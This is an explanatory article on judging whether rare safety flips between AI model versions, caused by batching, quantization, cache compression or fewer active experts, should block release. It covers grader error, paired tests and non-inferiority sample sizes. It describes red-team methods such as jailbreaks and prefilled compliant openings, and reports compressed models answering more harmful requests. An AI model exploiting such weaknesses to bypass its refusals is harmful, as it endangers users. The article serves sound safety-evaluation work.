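# When a rare safety change should block the release of an AI model

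## What is a small safety effect, and what is being decided?

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, test each version for safety before they release it. In a common test, they send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. When a company trains a successor, compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, or moves it to different serving software, it can send the same list again and compare the two counts. The counts rarely match exactly, but they often differ by only a fraction of a percent of the requests, and somebody has to decide whether to hold the new version back because of that difference.

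Even the way a server groups requests can produce such a difference. Suppose a model refuses a request for harmful instructions when the server processes it alone, but gives the instructions when the server processes the same prompt in a batch with several others, which operators do to keep costs down. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same both times. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) recorded rare changes of this kind in small open models, even when the software always picked the most probable next word. The likely cause is rounding. A processor can add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so the sums differ slightly. Where refusing and answering were almost equally probable, that slight difference can change how the reply begins.

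### The basic terms

A change like this is a *safety flip*, meaning that the same prompt gets a safe response under one condition and an unsafe one under another. A flip can go in either direction, so a prompt that the model used to answer and now refuses also counts. The *flip rate* is the share of tested prompts whose safety label changes between the two conditions. The labels usually come from a *grader*, an automated rule or a second model that marks each response safe or unsafe, because reading many thousands of responses by hand is impractical. Graders make mistakes, so careful evaluators add *adjudication*, in which people review the cases that the grader flagged and discard any that the grader got wrong.

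A test list consists largely of requests that real users seldom make, so its flip rate is not the rate among real users. Estimating the effect on real users requires two more quantities. The *base rate* is the share of real traffic made up of the kind of request being tested, and *exposure* is the number of times the failure could occur in use. For example, if a hypothetical service has 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 contains a request for help with a weapon, its exposure is 1,000 conversations a day. If a new version gives unsafe answers to an extra 0.2% of those requests, the service gives two more unsafe answers a day.

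*Severity* is how bad the harm would be. Two more answers a day could give two people information found in any library, or a working plan for a poison. A *regression* is a safety measurement that is worse for the candidate (the version up for release) than for the version it replaces. A *release gate* is a test result or judgement that a developer requires before releasing a model. It may be a numerical limit, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that the candidate answers, or a named person's signature.

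### The same average from different answers

Comparing two averages is the obvious way to look for a regression, and it loses a lot of information. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, put 562 harmful requests to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and to a 4-bit copy of it. Such a copy stores each weight as one of only sixteen values, which cuts the model to about a quarter of its size. To make refusal harder, Kaya had both versions continue from the first eight tokens (word fragments) of a compliant reply, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use: the original produced harmful content for 30.6% of the prompts with this head start and for 6.4% without it. A larger model acted as grader. Each prompt falls into one of four cells:

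| | 4-bit copy: safe | 4-bit copy: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: safe | 338 | 52 | 390 |
| Original: unsafe | 52 | 120 | 172 |
| Total | 390 | 172 | 562 |

(Kaya gives the 338, the 120, the 104 prompts on which the two versions differ and a net shift of zero. The two 52s follow by arithmetic.)

Both versions gave 172 unsafe responses, so the averages don't show that 104 prompts, or 18.5%, changed label after compression. The *gross* change, which counts only new unsafe responses, is 52, and the *net* change, which subtracts the unsafe responses that disappeared, is zero.

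The size of an effect also depends on the denominator. Those 52 new unsafe responses are 9.3% of all the prompts but 13.3% of the prompts that the original model handled safely. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, similarly divide by the original model's refusals. They report that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when they compressed the cache that holds its working record of a conversation. This is a fair measure of lost refusals, but it leaves out prompts that moved from compliance to refusal, so it isn't directly comparable with a flip rate or a net change.

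A high flip rate does not show a regression either. Kaya ran the same test on another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 101 prompts changed their label, almost as many as for Llama. This time 68 became unsafe and 33 became safe, raising the share of unsafe responses from 18.0% to 24.2%. The Qwen copy was worse than its original and the Llama copy was not, but the two flip counts were too similar to reveal that difference.

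There is a good argument for ignoring the 52 new unsafe responses from the Llama copy. With the usual random sampling, two runs of the unchanged original disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, so the copy behaved much like another run of the same model. Repeating the test might produce a different 52. The argument is weaker if the new failures are worse than the ones that vanished. If the copy gave 52 more recipes for explosives and 52 fewer insults, for example, it would be less safe, but the net count would not change. Counting the new failures separately and reading the responses would catch this.

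Flips towards refusal can have drawbacks too. On a separate set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk the model out of its safety training), the Llama copy complied 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. But in what Kaya describes as an exploratory comparison, the copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had not become better at telling the two apart.

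### Where flip counting came from

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), the usual reference for compressed language models, counted the answers that flipped from correct to incorrect or back after compression. Across seven standard tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Adding random noise to the weights had much the same effect. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy went from 49.39% to 48.97%, and 8.23% of its answers flipped. The answers that changed tended to be those where the model's two best options had been nearly tied. Near-ties are also the most natural explanation for the batching case.

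They rightly claimed to be first only for flips caused by compression, because the idea itself is older. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues at Google, 2016) called the share of changed predictions "churn". It pointed out that if one classifier is right 90% of the time and its successor 91%, as few as 1% or as many as 19% of the predictions may have changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) separated changes from wrong to right from changes from right to wrong, and called the second kind negative flips. Its example was a pair of image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Each was 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. The paper took the word "regression" from software engineering, where it means that something got worse after an update, even if the product as a whole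 got better.

Safety evaluators adapted the term "flip" by replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "safe" and "unsafe", but its meaning still needs checking in each new paper. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), for example, uses it to mean a change in the most probable next token, which may not affect whether the whole reply is safe.

### Significant is not the same as important

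Evaluators can use a paired table to test whether chance explains the difference between the two versions. The standard test, McNemar's, uses only the flips, because prompts whose label stayed the same don't show the direction of the change. If only chance were at work, flips towards unsafe and flips towards safe would be about equally common. A result is *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, by convention usually less than 5% of the time. Kaya's split of 68 against 33 easily meets that threshold. A split of 52 against 52 doesn't, because it is perfectly even.

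Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of changed predictions. Cormier and colleagues calculated how many of a new classifier's changed predictions must be improvements for the result to be significant. It needs nine out of ten, but only 5,083 out of 10,000, which is barely more than half. So a tiny difference can be significant if the test is large enough, and a large difference can go undetected if the test is small.

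*Practical importance* is the separate question of whether the change, if real, should affect what anyone does. Two invented tests on the service with 10 million daily conversations show how much the two can differ.

In one, the developer sends the same million requests for an insulting poem about a colleague to the old version and the candidate. The candidate writes 300 poems that the old version refused to write, and refuses to write 200 that the old version wrote. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 100,000 tests, so the change is almost certainly real. The candidate writes 100 more insulting poems per million requests. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, the service will produce one more insulting poem a day, and hardly anyone would delay a release over that.

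In the other, the developer sends 1,000 requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. The old version refuses all of them, and the candidate gives a usable recipe in three cases. If the two versions were equally safe, three flips would all go in the same direction one time in four, so the difference is far from statistically significant. But suppose the true increase is 0.3% and one conversation in a million contains such a request. The service would then give out about eleven recipes a year. It would be reckless for the release report to say only "no significant change". The test was too small to show whether the candidate is worse, and the candidate did produce three usable recipes. The old version might also have produced three on another day. In that case the candidate is no worse, and the developer has learned that both versions are dangerous.

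A plain significance test is therefore a poor basis for a release decision on its own. A non-inferiority test suits the decision better because it checks whether any worsening is smaller than a margin the evaluators fixed beforehand.

### Which changes need a decision, and what the choices are

A new model is the obvious candidate for a safety test, and Yan and colleagues found that even repeating the same training leads to different mistakes. A compressed copy also needs a release decision, although often nobody makes one. Kaya notes that third parties often produce 4-bit copies with a single command and usually check only whether the copy is still capable. The developer's release gate applied to the original model, but many people on phones and laptops use a compressed copy.

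Changes to the serving setup are even easier to overlook. Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. An operator can save time by changing one line of configuration to use fewer experts per token. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested this change on nine models. One of them, Qwen1.5-MoE, answered 46.6% of harmful requests with four experts per token and 65.0% with three, under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. Its scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points. On the same harmful requests without the jailbreak, the net change was zero. A test can therefore understate a regression, or miss it entirely, if it leaves out the conditions in which the regression appears.

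A new system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every conversation, also belongs on the list because it changes the text the model responds to, even though the weights stay the same. The date can also affect a comparison. Llama's default template writes the current date into each prompt, so Kaya used the same date in every run to make runs from different days comparable.

Once a test has turned up a regression, the people responsible have roughly five choices:

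- They can release the candidate as it is.
- They can fix it and test again. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this by running all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, which brought Qwen1.5-MoE back to within a point of its original rate and kept most of the extra speed.
- They can restrict it, by limiting who has access, removing a feature or placing a separate filter in front of it.
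- They can delay it until a larger test or a better safeguard is ready.
- They can cancel it.

Blocking a release also carries risk, because the old version stays in service and keeps giving unsafe responses, including those that the candidate would have removed. Some releases are also easier to undo than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can go back to the previous version within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer may therefore be justified in releasing a model on its own servers but delaying the release of downloadable weights, even if the measured regression is the same.

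The choice between them rests on four questions, best taken in order. Is the change real, or would a second run of the old version have differed just as much? If it is real, how often would it occur in use, given the base rate and the exposure? How bad would each occurrence be? And what rate of harm of that severity is tolerable? Developers can answer the first two, at least roughly, from tests and traffic records. Judging severity requires knowing what a person could do with the response. The tolerable rate is a decision about acceptable risk, so no experiment can supply it. Developers do better to make that decision before the test, because a team that already knows its result and its launch date can usually find a number that allows the release.

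## How much of a small measured change is real?

When a test reports flips in half a percent of comparisons, nearly all of them may be grader mistakes. In Kadadekar's experiments with batched requests, an automated grader counted safety flips in 0.51% of comparisons. After a person read the flagged replies, Kadadekar estimated the genuine rate at about 0.16%, and even that estimate is less certain than it appears.

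### The batching experiments

Kadadekar ran four studies, labelled A to D. In Study A, three small models (Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion) answered the same prompts alone and in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, always picking the most probable next word. Some prompts tested safety, with requests for harmful instructions, jailbreaks and questions that invite a biased answer, and others tested capability, with multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. The capability prompts served as a control, because if batching disturbs replies at random, the labels given to safety and capability replies should change about equally often. Counting each prompt once per batch size, safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%.

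The grader was a set of text patterns that looked for refusal phrases. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a longer account of Study A, reports that these patterns missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. Fixing the bug removed five of 49 candidate flips, all of which came from one prompt and had counted as flips towards unsafe. Of the remaining 44, 26 were towards unsafe and 18 towards safe. Chance alone would produce an imbalance like that nearly three times in ten.

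In the same report, a rerun on 187 prompts per model changed safety labels in 1.68% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.42%. The experimenters had picked many of those prompts because their labels had flipped before or because they were close to the border between safe and unsafe. The rerun is therefore good evidence that some prompts are unstable, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common they are.

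A reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and judged 17 of them genuine. Most of the rest were refusals worded differently. A grader that recognises "I can't help with that" as a refusal may not recognise "That's something I'd rather stay away from", so it may count a reworded refusal as a switch to compliance.

In Study B, Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the gap between safety and capability disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The safety flip rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Of the flips with a clear direction, 159 went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance, so batching made this set of models slightly more cautious.

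The type of safety training didn't predict which models were fragile. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), which covers the same experiments, notes that an earlier analysis with only one model per category had found such a link, but that it disappeared once the groups were balanced in size. The best predictor was how often batching changed the text of a model's replies in any way, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). This correlation is somewhat suspect because nobody reviewed Study B's flips by hand, and most false flips in Study A came from rephrased refusals. A model that often rephrases its replies would have more false flips even if its decisions to refuse never changed.

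In Study C, Kadadekar tested whether it matters *which* other requests share the batch. Commercial servers use continuous batching, in which new requests join as earlier ones finish, so one customer's prompt may run alongside anyone else's. Across 14,250 records, he found no overall effect. But the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points (its minimum detectable effect). That is about 30 times the 0.16% from Study A, so the test could not have detected an effect as small as Study A's.

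The direction of the few flips in Study C is harder to dismiss, because 28 of the 31 went towards unsafe, which would hardly ever happen by chance. But Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The 31 flips also come from three conditions that reused the same prompts, so a dozen unstable prompts could account for nearly all of them. And the much larger number of flips in Study B leaned the other way. Study C's result deserves a repeat at ten times the size more than any other here, because flips that nearly all go towards unsafe do not cancel out.

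In Study D, Kadadekar tested the suspected cause, rounding. A language model's arithmetic runs on kernels, small programs that each carry out one step on the graphics processor. A standard kernel splits a long list of numbers into pieces, and the fastest split depends on the amount of work, so the order of addition changes with the batch size. A batch-invariant kernel always splits the list the same way, so a request gets exactly the same sums whether it is processed alone or with 31 others.

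Kadadekar reran 55 candidate flips from Study A on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. With standard kernels, 22 labels and the text of 25 replies changed. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or replies changed. Since the texts were identical, the difference can't come from the grader. This is the paper's strongest evidence that rounding causes the flips.

Retesting these 55 cases doesn't give a flip rate, because all of them had flipped before. The retest used a data-centre chip instead of the original laptop chip, and 33 cases did not flip again, which suggests that a flip found on one machine may not exist on another. A batch-invariant kernel, which is somewhat slower, makes replies consistent but not necessarily safe. If its fixed order of addition happens to tip the model towards complying with a prompt, the model will comply every time.

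### Checking the 0.16%

The published correction doesn't match the 0.51% figure. Banterhearts Research Lab takes 17/63 of 0.6%, which gives 0.16%, whereas 17/63 of 0.51% is 0.14%. The higher starting figure may date from before the apostrophe fix, since 0.51% times 49/44 is 0.57%, which rounds to 0.6%, but that is a guess. Kadadekar's paper also doesn't explain how the 63 candidates the reviewer read relate to the 44 that remained after the fix.

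The sample size matters more than the gap between 0.14% and 0.16%. If the 63 cases are typical of what the grader flags, the genuine share could plausibly be between 18% and 39%. Applying that share to 0.51% gives a range of 0.09% to 0.20%, so "one or two in a thousand" is about as precise as these data allow.

Only one person reviewed the cases, so we can't tell how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. If the reviewer had judged five borderline cases differently, all in the same direction, the count of genuine cases would have been 12 or 22 instead of 17.

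Flips that the grader never flagged are a bigger problem. Suppose a model replies "I can't recommend this" when it runs alone, but in a batch it writes the same sentence and then gives the instructions. A grader that searches for refusal phrases marks both replies as refusals, so the pair never reaches the reviewer. If one in 1,000 unflagged pairs contained a flip like this, the true rate would be about 0.26%, not 0.16%. A reviewer checking 100 random unflagged pairs would find no hidden flip nine times out of ten.

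It is also unclear what the 0.16% measures. Study A counts biased answers as safety failures. *Technical Report 138 v2* also counts untruthful answers, whereas Kadadekar's paper lists the truthfulness questions among the capability controls. The figure is therefore not the rate at which batching produces new instructions for making weapons, and multiplying it by a large service's traffic would not estimate how many such instructions the service would produce. The models in Study A had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the study has no data on how often the much larger commercial models flip.

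### Why grader mistakes dominate at low rates

A grader can be right more than 99% of the time and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 160 of 100,000 pairs of replies really flipped (0.16%), and the grader catches 90% of real flips but wrongly flags 0.5% of the other pairs. It would flag 144 real flips and about 499 false ones. The test would then report about 643 flips, or 0.64%, of which only 22% are real. These error rates are invented, but the outcome is close to what Kadadekar's reviewer found.

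The same grader does well when failures are common. If 20% of the pairs had really flipped, it would flag 18.4% of them all, and 98% of the flagged pairs would be real flips. False flags distort the result mainly when real flips are rare, because nearly every pair is then one that the grader could flag by mistake.

Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they screen for a rare disease, and they use the Rogan–Gladen correction to deal with it. Call the true flip rate *r*, the share of real flips that the grader catches *s*, and the share of unflipped pairs that it wrongly flags *f*. The reported rate *R* is the caught flips plus the false flags:

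*R* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Solving for the true rate gives:

*r* = (*R* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the numbers above, (0.643% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) gives back 0.16%. In practice nobody knows *f* exactly, and the answer depends on it heavily. The table keeps the reported rate at 0.643% and the catch rate at 90%, and changes only the assumed rate of false flags:

| Assumed false-flag rate | Corrected flip rate |
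|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.38% |
| 0.4% | 0.27% |
| 0.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.7% | below zero, which is impossible |

Raising the assumed false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.6% cuts the corrected rate by more than two thirds. The catch rate matters far less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the corrected rate from 0.16% to 0.18%. To know the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 19,000 unflipped pairs by hand. For effects this small, the formula is therefore more useful for showing how unreliable a raw count is than for correcting it.

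Reading every flagged pair takes much less work. In the example, that means reading 643 pairs, which removes the false flags without the need to estimate their rate. To account for the flips that the grader missed, somebody also has to read a random sample of the unflagged pairs.

Kaya did both for the 4-bit copies described earlier, in the test that gives the model the opening words of a compliant reply. Kaya read every pair in which the model grader had labelled the two replies differently. For each model, Kaya also read 25 random pairs in which the grader had called both replies safe, and 25 in which it had called both unsafe. The replies appeared in random order, with nothing to show which version had written them. Kaya weighted each sampled pair to represent its share of the unread pairs.

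For Qwen2.5-3B, the grader found 101 flips, but only 43 of them were flips by Kaya's own labels. Those 43 leaned more heavily towards harm than the full 101, with the compressed copy giving the harmful reply in 34 and the original in nine. The grader also missed many harmful replies, marking 21.1% of replies as harmful against an estimated 38.3% by the human labels. Many replies were cut off at the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply. Kaya counted those as harmful, and the grader often did not.

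The estimated worsening rose from 6.2 to 19.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya read only 25 of the roughly 393 pairs that the grader had called safe both times, so each one represented about 16 prompts, or 2.8 percentage points. The 43 confirmed flips contribute only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points, and the rest comes from a handful of sampled pairs. The copy got worse by both counts, but the size of the change is still uncertain, and Kaya was the only person labelling.

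If a grader errs equally often on two versions of a model, it produces false flips in both directions, and they cancel in the net change. The errors may not cancel when the candidate writes differently from its predecessor, for example because it has learned a new way to phrase refusals. The five apostrophe errors did not cancel, because all of them made the candidate look more harmful.

Graders also disagree with each other, sometimes badly. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, an earlier report in the same series as Banterhearts' account of the batching work, gives a kappa of 0.147 between its automated classifiers and model graders, and 0.013 on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Kappa can be low when nearly all replies deserve the same label, so these values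 don't prove the classifiers are useless, but they make a difference of half a percent between two of their counts hard to trust.

The grader may change between tests. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined how compression affects reward models, which score replies and can serve as graders. One changed 2.68% of its verdicts after compression, while its accuracy moved by only 0.34 points. Nearly all such changes were on close calls. Qwen2.5-3B, used as a judge, changed 37.6% of its verdicts under a crude 4-bit method. A team that updates or compresses its grader after testing the old model should therefore regrade that model's replies, or it may blame the candidate for a change in the grader.

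### How often replies change anyway

Even a perfect grader would find that some labels flip between two runs of the same model. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The seed starts the random choice of words, and the temperature sets how random that choice is, from not at all at zero to fairly random at 1.0. A grader labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

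In the study's most quoted result, from its first release in December 2025, 32% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B got more than one label over the 20 runs. A larger Llama model was the grader. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the grader, the share was 27.3%. The two graders agreed on 89.1% of the labels they both gave, with a kappa of 0.62. Across the four models, the share was between 18% and 28% with Haiku as the grader. Much of this variation came from hedged answers. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

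Comparing 32% with 0.16% exaggerates the difference, because a prompt has 20 chances to change in Larsen's count and only one in a comparison of two replies. If every prompt had a 2% chance of an unusual label on each run, about a third of them would show one at least once in 20 runs, but two single runs would disagree on only 4%. A more useful figure from Larsen is that one reply from Llama matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of the requests. At temperature zero, one reply matched the majority label of five runs for 98.7%. Even then, a single reply would be misleading for 1.3% of prompts, which is several times the batching rate.

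Some of the remaining instability came from the grader. Larsen found that Haiku gave different labels to the two replies in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5. Haiku was running at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were partly random. The Llama figure alone is nearly as large as the flip rate that Kadadekar first measured. This particular error is easy to fix by giving identical texts the same label. The eightfold difference between the two models is a harder problem, because it means that an error rate measured on one model may be quite wrong for its successor.

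Temperature also has a larger effect than the average attack success rate shows. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at six temperatures and three levels of precision, with six models jointly grading the responses. At temperature 1.0, the flip rate reached 53% for the most vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

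Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, avoided the grader problem by using two models that choose one option from a fixed list, so a flip is simply a different choice. On 2,400 questions, going from one request at a time to batches of eight changed eight choices for the smaller model (0.33%) and 15 for the larger (0.62%). Restarting a server with the same settings changed anywhere from none to 22 choices (0.92%). The questions covered topics such as customer requests and general knowledge, not safety. Still, the result makes it more plausible that batching changes a few answers in a thousand, though some restarts changed as many.

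An evaluator can measure this background directly by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs, as Kaya did for Llama.

### Compression has larger effects

Compression can change refusal rates far more than batching does, though not consistently in one direction. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and numerical format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the usual measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the drop. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods for making 4-bit copies of a model.

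Grader error can't explain drops that large. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the replies, it agreed with the original model grader on 89.9% of them. Disagreement on a tenth of the labels could easily hide an effect of 0.16%, but it would hardly create a fall of 60 points. The exact sizes depend on the method of counting. The 68-point fall was in a GPTQ copy, yet by the model grader's count no GPTQ copy changed by more than 51 points. One of the nine, a 3-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, lost 13.6 points on the main count, but by the model grader's count no copy in that format changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the 10-point minimum fall that Kadadekar set for the dangerous group.

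Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit AWQ compression left the share of successful attacks unchanged or lower in seven of their nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before compression, where the share rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Kaya and Kadadekar got different results for AWQ copies of the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its refusal rate fell by 22.7 points in Kadadekar's test, while in Kaya's its compliance with jailbreaks rose by one point, which is well within chance. They tested with different prompts and made the copies with different software, so both results may be correct.

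Kaya's experiments help explain why such results disagree. Rounding changes each weight slightly, and these errors form a pattern. Kaya made six altered copies of Llama-3.2-3B by shuffling the errors or replacing them with random noise of the same size. Compliance with jailbreaks fell by 10.3 points in the real rounded copy. In the altered copies it fell by only 1.1 points on average, with individual results ranging from a fall of 7.3 to a rise of 6.5. Reversing the sign of every real error raised compliance by 3.7 points (not significant on its own), and halving the errors lowered it by 5.8. The drop therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors in that copy, and another 4-bit copy of the same model could behave differently.

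A measured change can be real for the tested file and still predict nothing about the next one. Kaya's halved errors barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the effect. Copies with 8 bits per weight did better. In the test with a compliant opening, they changed the safety label of 3% to 10% of the prompts, but none shifted the overall rate significantly.

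Xu and colleagues found a similar mixture of flips and small net changes when they compressed the conversation cache. They tested 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B stopped refusing 20.2% of the requests it had previously refused, but its overall refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% because it lost about 23 refusals and gained about 16. Gemma-2-9B lost just 0.4% of its refusals with the same compression. The study covered eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no level of compression that was safe for all of them, so a developer can't rely on a result from another model.

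## How large must a test be to rule out a harmful change?

A test that finds no increase in unsafe responses is reassuring only if it was large enough to detect one. Detecting a small increase takes far more prompts than most safety tests contain. Suppose 0.5% of prompts change their safety label between two versions of a model. A developer would need about 31,000 prompts to show that the share of unsafe responses has risen by less than 0.1 percentage points, and about 3.1 million to show that it has risen by less than 0.01 points.

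### Testing the direction of the flips

McNemar's test treats each flip as the toss of a coin. If the two versions are equally safe, chance typically produces a gap of about √(*b* + *c*) between the number of flips towards unsafe (*b*) and the number towards safe (*c*). Dividing the actual gap by the typical one gives:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A *z* beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. In Kadadekar's batching test on 15 models, 159 flips went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The gap is 78 and √240 is about 15.5, so *z* is about 5 in the direction of refusal. If the flips were independent, chance would produce so uneven a split about once in two million tests. Yet 78 flips among 127,224 records make a net difference of only 0.06 percentage points. (The difference per safety prompt is somewhat larger, because the records include capability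 prompts.)

The formula is only approximate when there are few flips, so an exact binomial test is better. It adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one. The total (the p-value) is about one in 215,000 for the 28 unsafe and three safe flips in Kadadekar's study of continuous batching.

That p-value is too small because the calculation assumes 31 independent coin tosses, but one unstable prompt could flip in all three of the study's conditions and be counted three times. Kadadekar's reported percentages fit splits of 11 to 1, 9 to 1 and 8 to 1. Their separate p-values are about 0.006, 0.02 and 0.04, which are still suggestive but much larger than one in 215,000. The split of 159 to 81 has the same problem, since each prompt ran at several batch sizes.

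In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided version of the exact test for checking compressed models. They tried it on 25,282 questions with two 8-bit variants of Llama-3.1 8B, one with a compressed model and the other with a compressed conversation cache. The variants flipped similar shares of the answers, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first lost no accuracy while the second lost 0.79 points (p-value about 0.00002). The test can distinguish these cases because it compares each variant with the original model prompt by prompt. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Making up for that would take about five times as many questions.

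### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B further on correct medical advice, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 79%. The test had only 35 harmful requests, so a drop of that size was not statistically significant, but the model may well have become much less safe. A developer who releases a model whenever a test finds no significant harm can also make release more likely by testing less.

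A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Before the test, evaluators fix the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening they would still accept. They then estimate the worsening and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. The candidate passes only if:

estimated worsening + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Under this rule, a candidate that is truly worse by exactly the margin passes 5% of the time. A developer who blocks a release only when the harm is statistically significant in effect subtracts the 1.645 standard errors instead of adding them, so a noisier test is easier to pass.

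*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the candidate is 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. This candidate would be released 56% of the time if the rule were to release whenever there is no significant harm, but only 0.08% of the time under the non-inferiority rule.

A measured average within the margin does not show that the true change is within it. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), the planned rule allowed an agent's success rate to fall by at most 2 points, and all three model families met that margin on average. But for one family, Kimi, the confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) extended to a fall of 5 points, so the test had not shown that Kimi's true fall was within the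 margin.

The stricter rule can block good candidates when the test is small. Zhang and colleagues blended an old classifier of handwritten digits with a retrained one. The blends were slightly more accurate on average than the old classifier, but every one failed the non-inferiority test because the test had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit. Failing such a test may only mean that the developer needs more data, so it is not evidence of harm.

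### What a null result leaves open

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true change that a test of a given size would detect with a set probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 2.8 standard errors. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many prompts. Kaplan's test of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and its settings.

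In the continuous-batching study, Kadadekar found no overall effect and gave a minimum detectable effect of 4.7 points. If he used the conventional 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the standard error was about 1.7 points. Such a test would miss a real rise of 1 point about nine times in ten, and a rise of 4 points about one time in three. On the hypothetical service with 1,000 requests a day for help with a weapon, a 4-point rise would mean 40 more unsafe answers a day. Kadadekar accepts that his result doesn't exclude small effects that could matter in very busy or sensitive deployments.

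A test would miss a change exactly as large as its minimum detectable effect one time in five, so that effect is not an upper limit on the harm. Kaplan reports an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The data exclude changes outside this range, and a reader can judge whether a change as large as the bound would be acceptable.

### How many prompts a non-inferiority test needs

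When both versions answer the same prompts and are equally safe, the standard error of the net change is about √(discordance / *n*). *Discordance* is the flip rate between the two versions, and *n* is the number of prompts. For a good candidate to have a reasonable chance of passing, the margin must be wide enough to cover both the safety allowance in the rule and ordinary bad luck. That gives:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × discordance / margin²

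Here *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, which gives a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of passing one that is equally safe. The square of their sum is about 6.2. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the power of McNemar's test, which is its chance of detecting a real drop. Rearranging that formula gives the same expression, with the size of the drop in place of the margin.

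| Discordance | Prompts for a 0.1-point margin | Prompts for a 0.01-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (batching, after human review) | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 0.5% (batching, by automated grader) | 31,000 | 3.1 million |
| 18.9% (two randomly sampled runs of one model) | 1.2 million | 117 million |

A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many prompts. False flags from a grader also increase the number of prompts needed, because they count as discordance. If reviewers remove them and the discordance rate falls from 0.5% to 0.16%, the test needs a third as many prompts.

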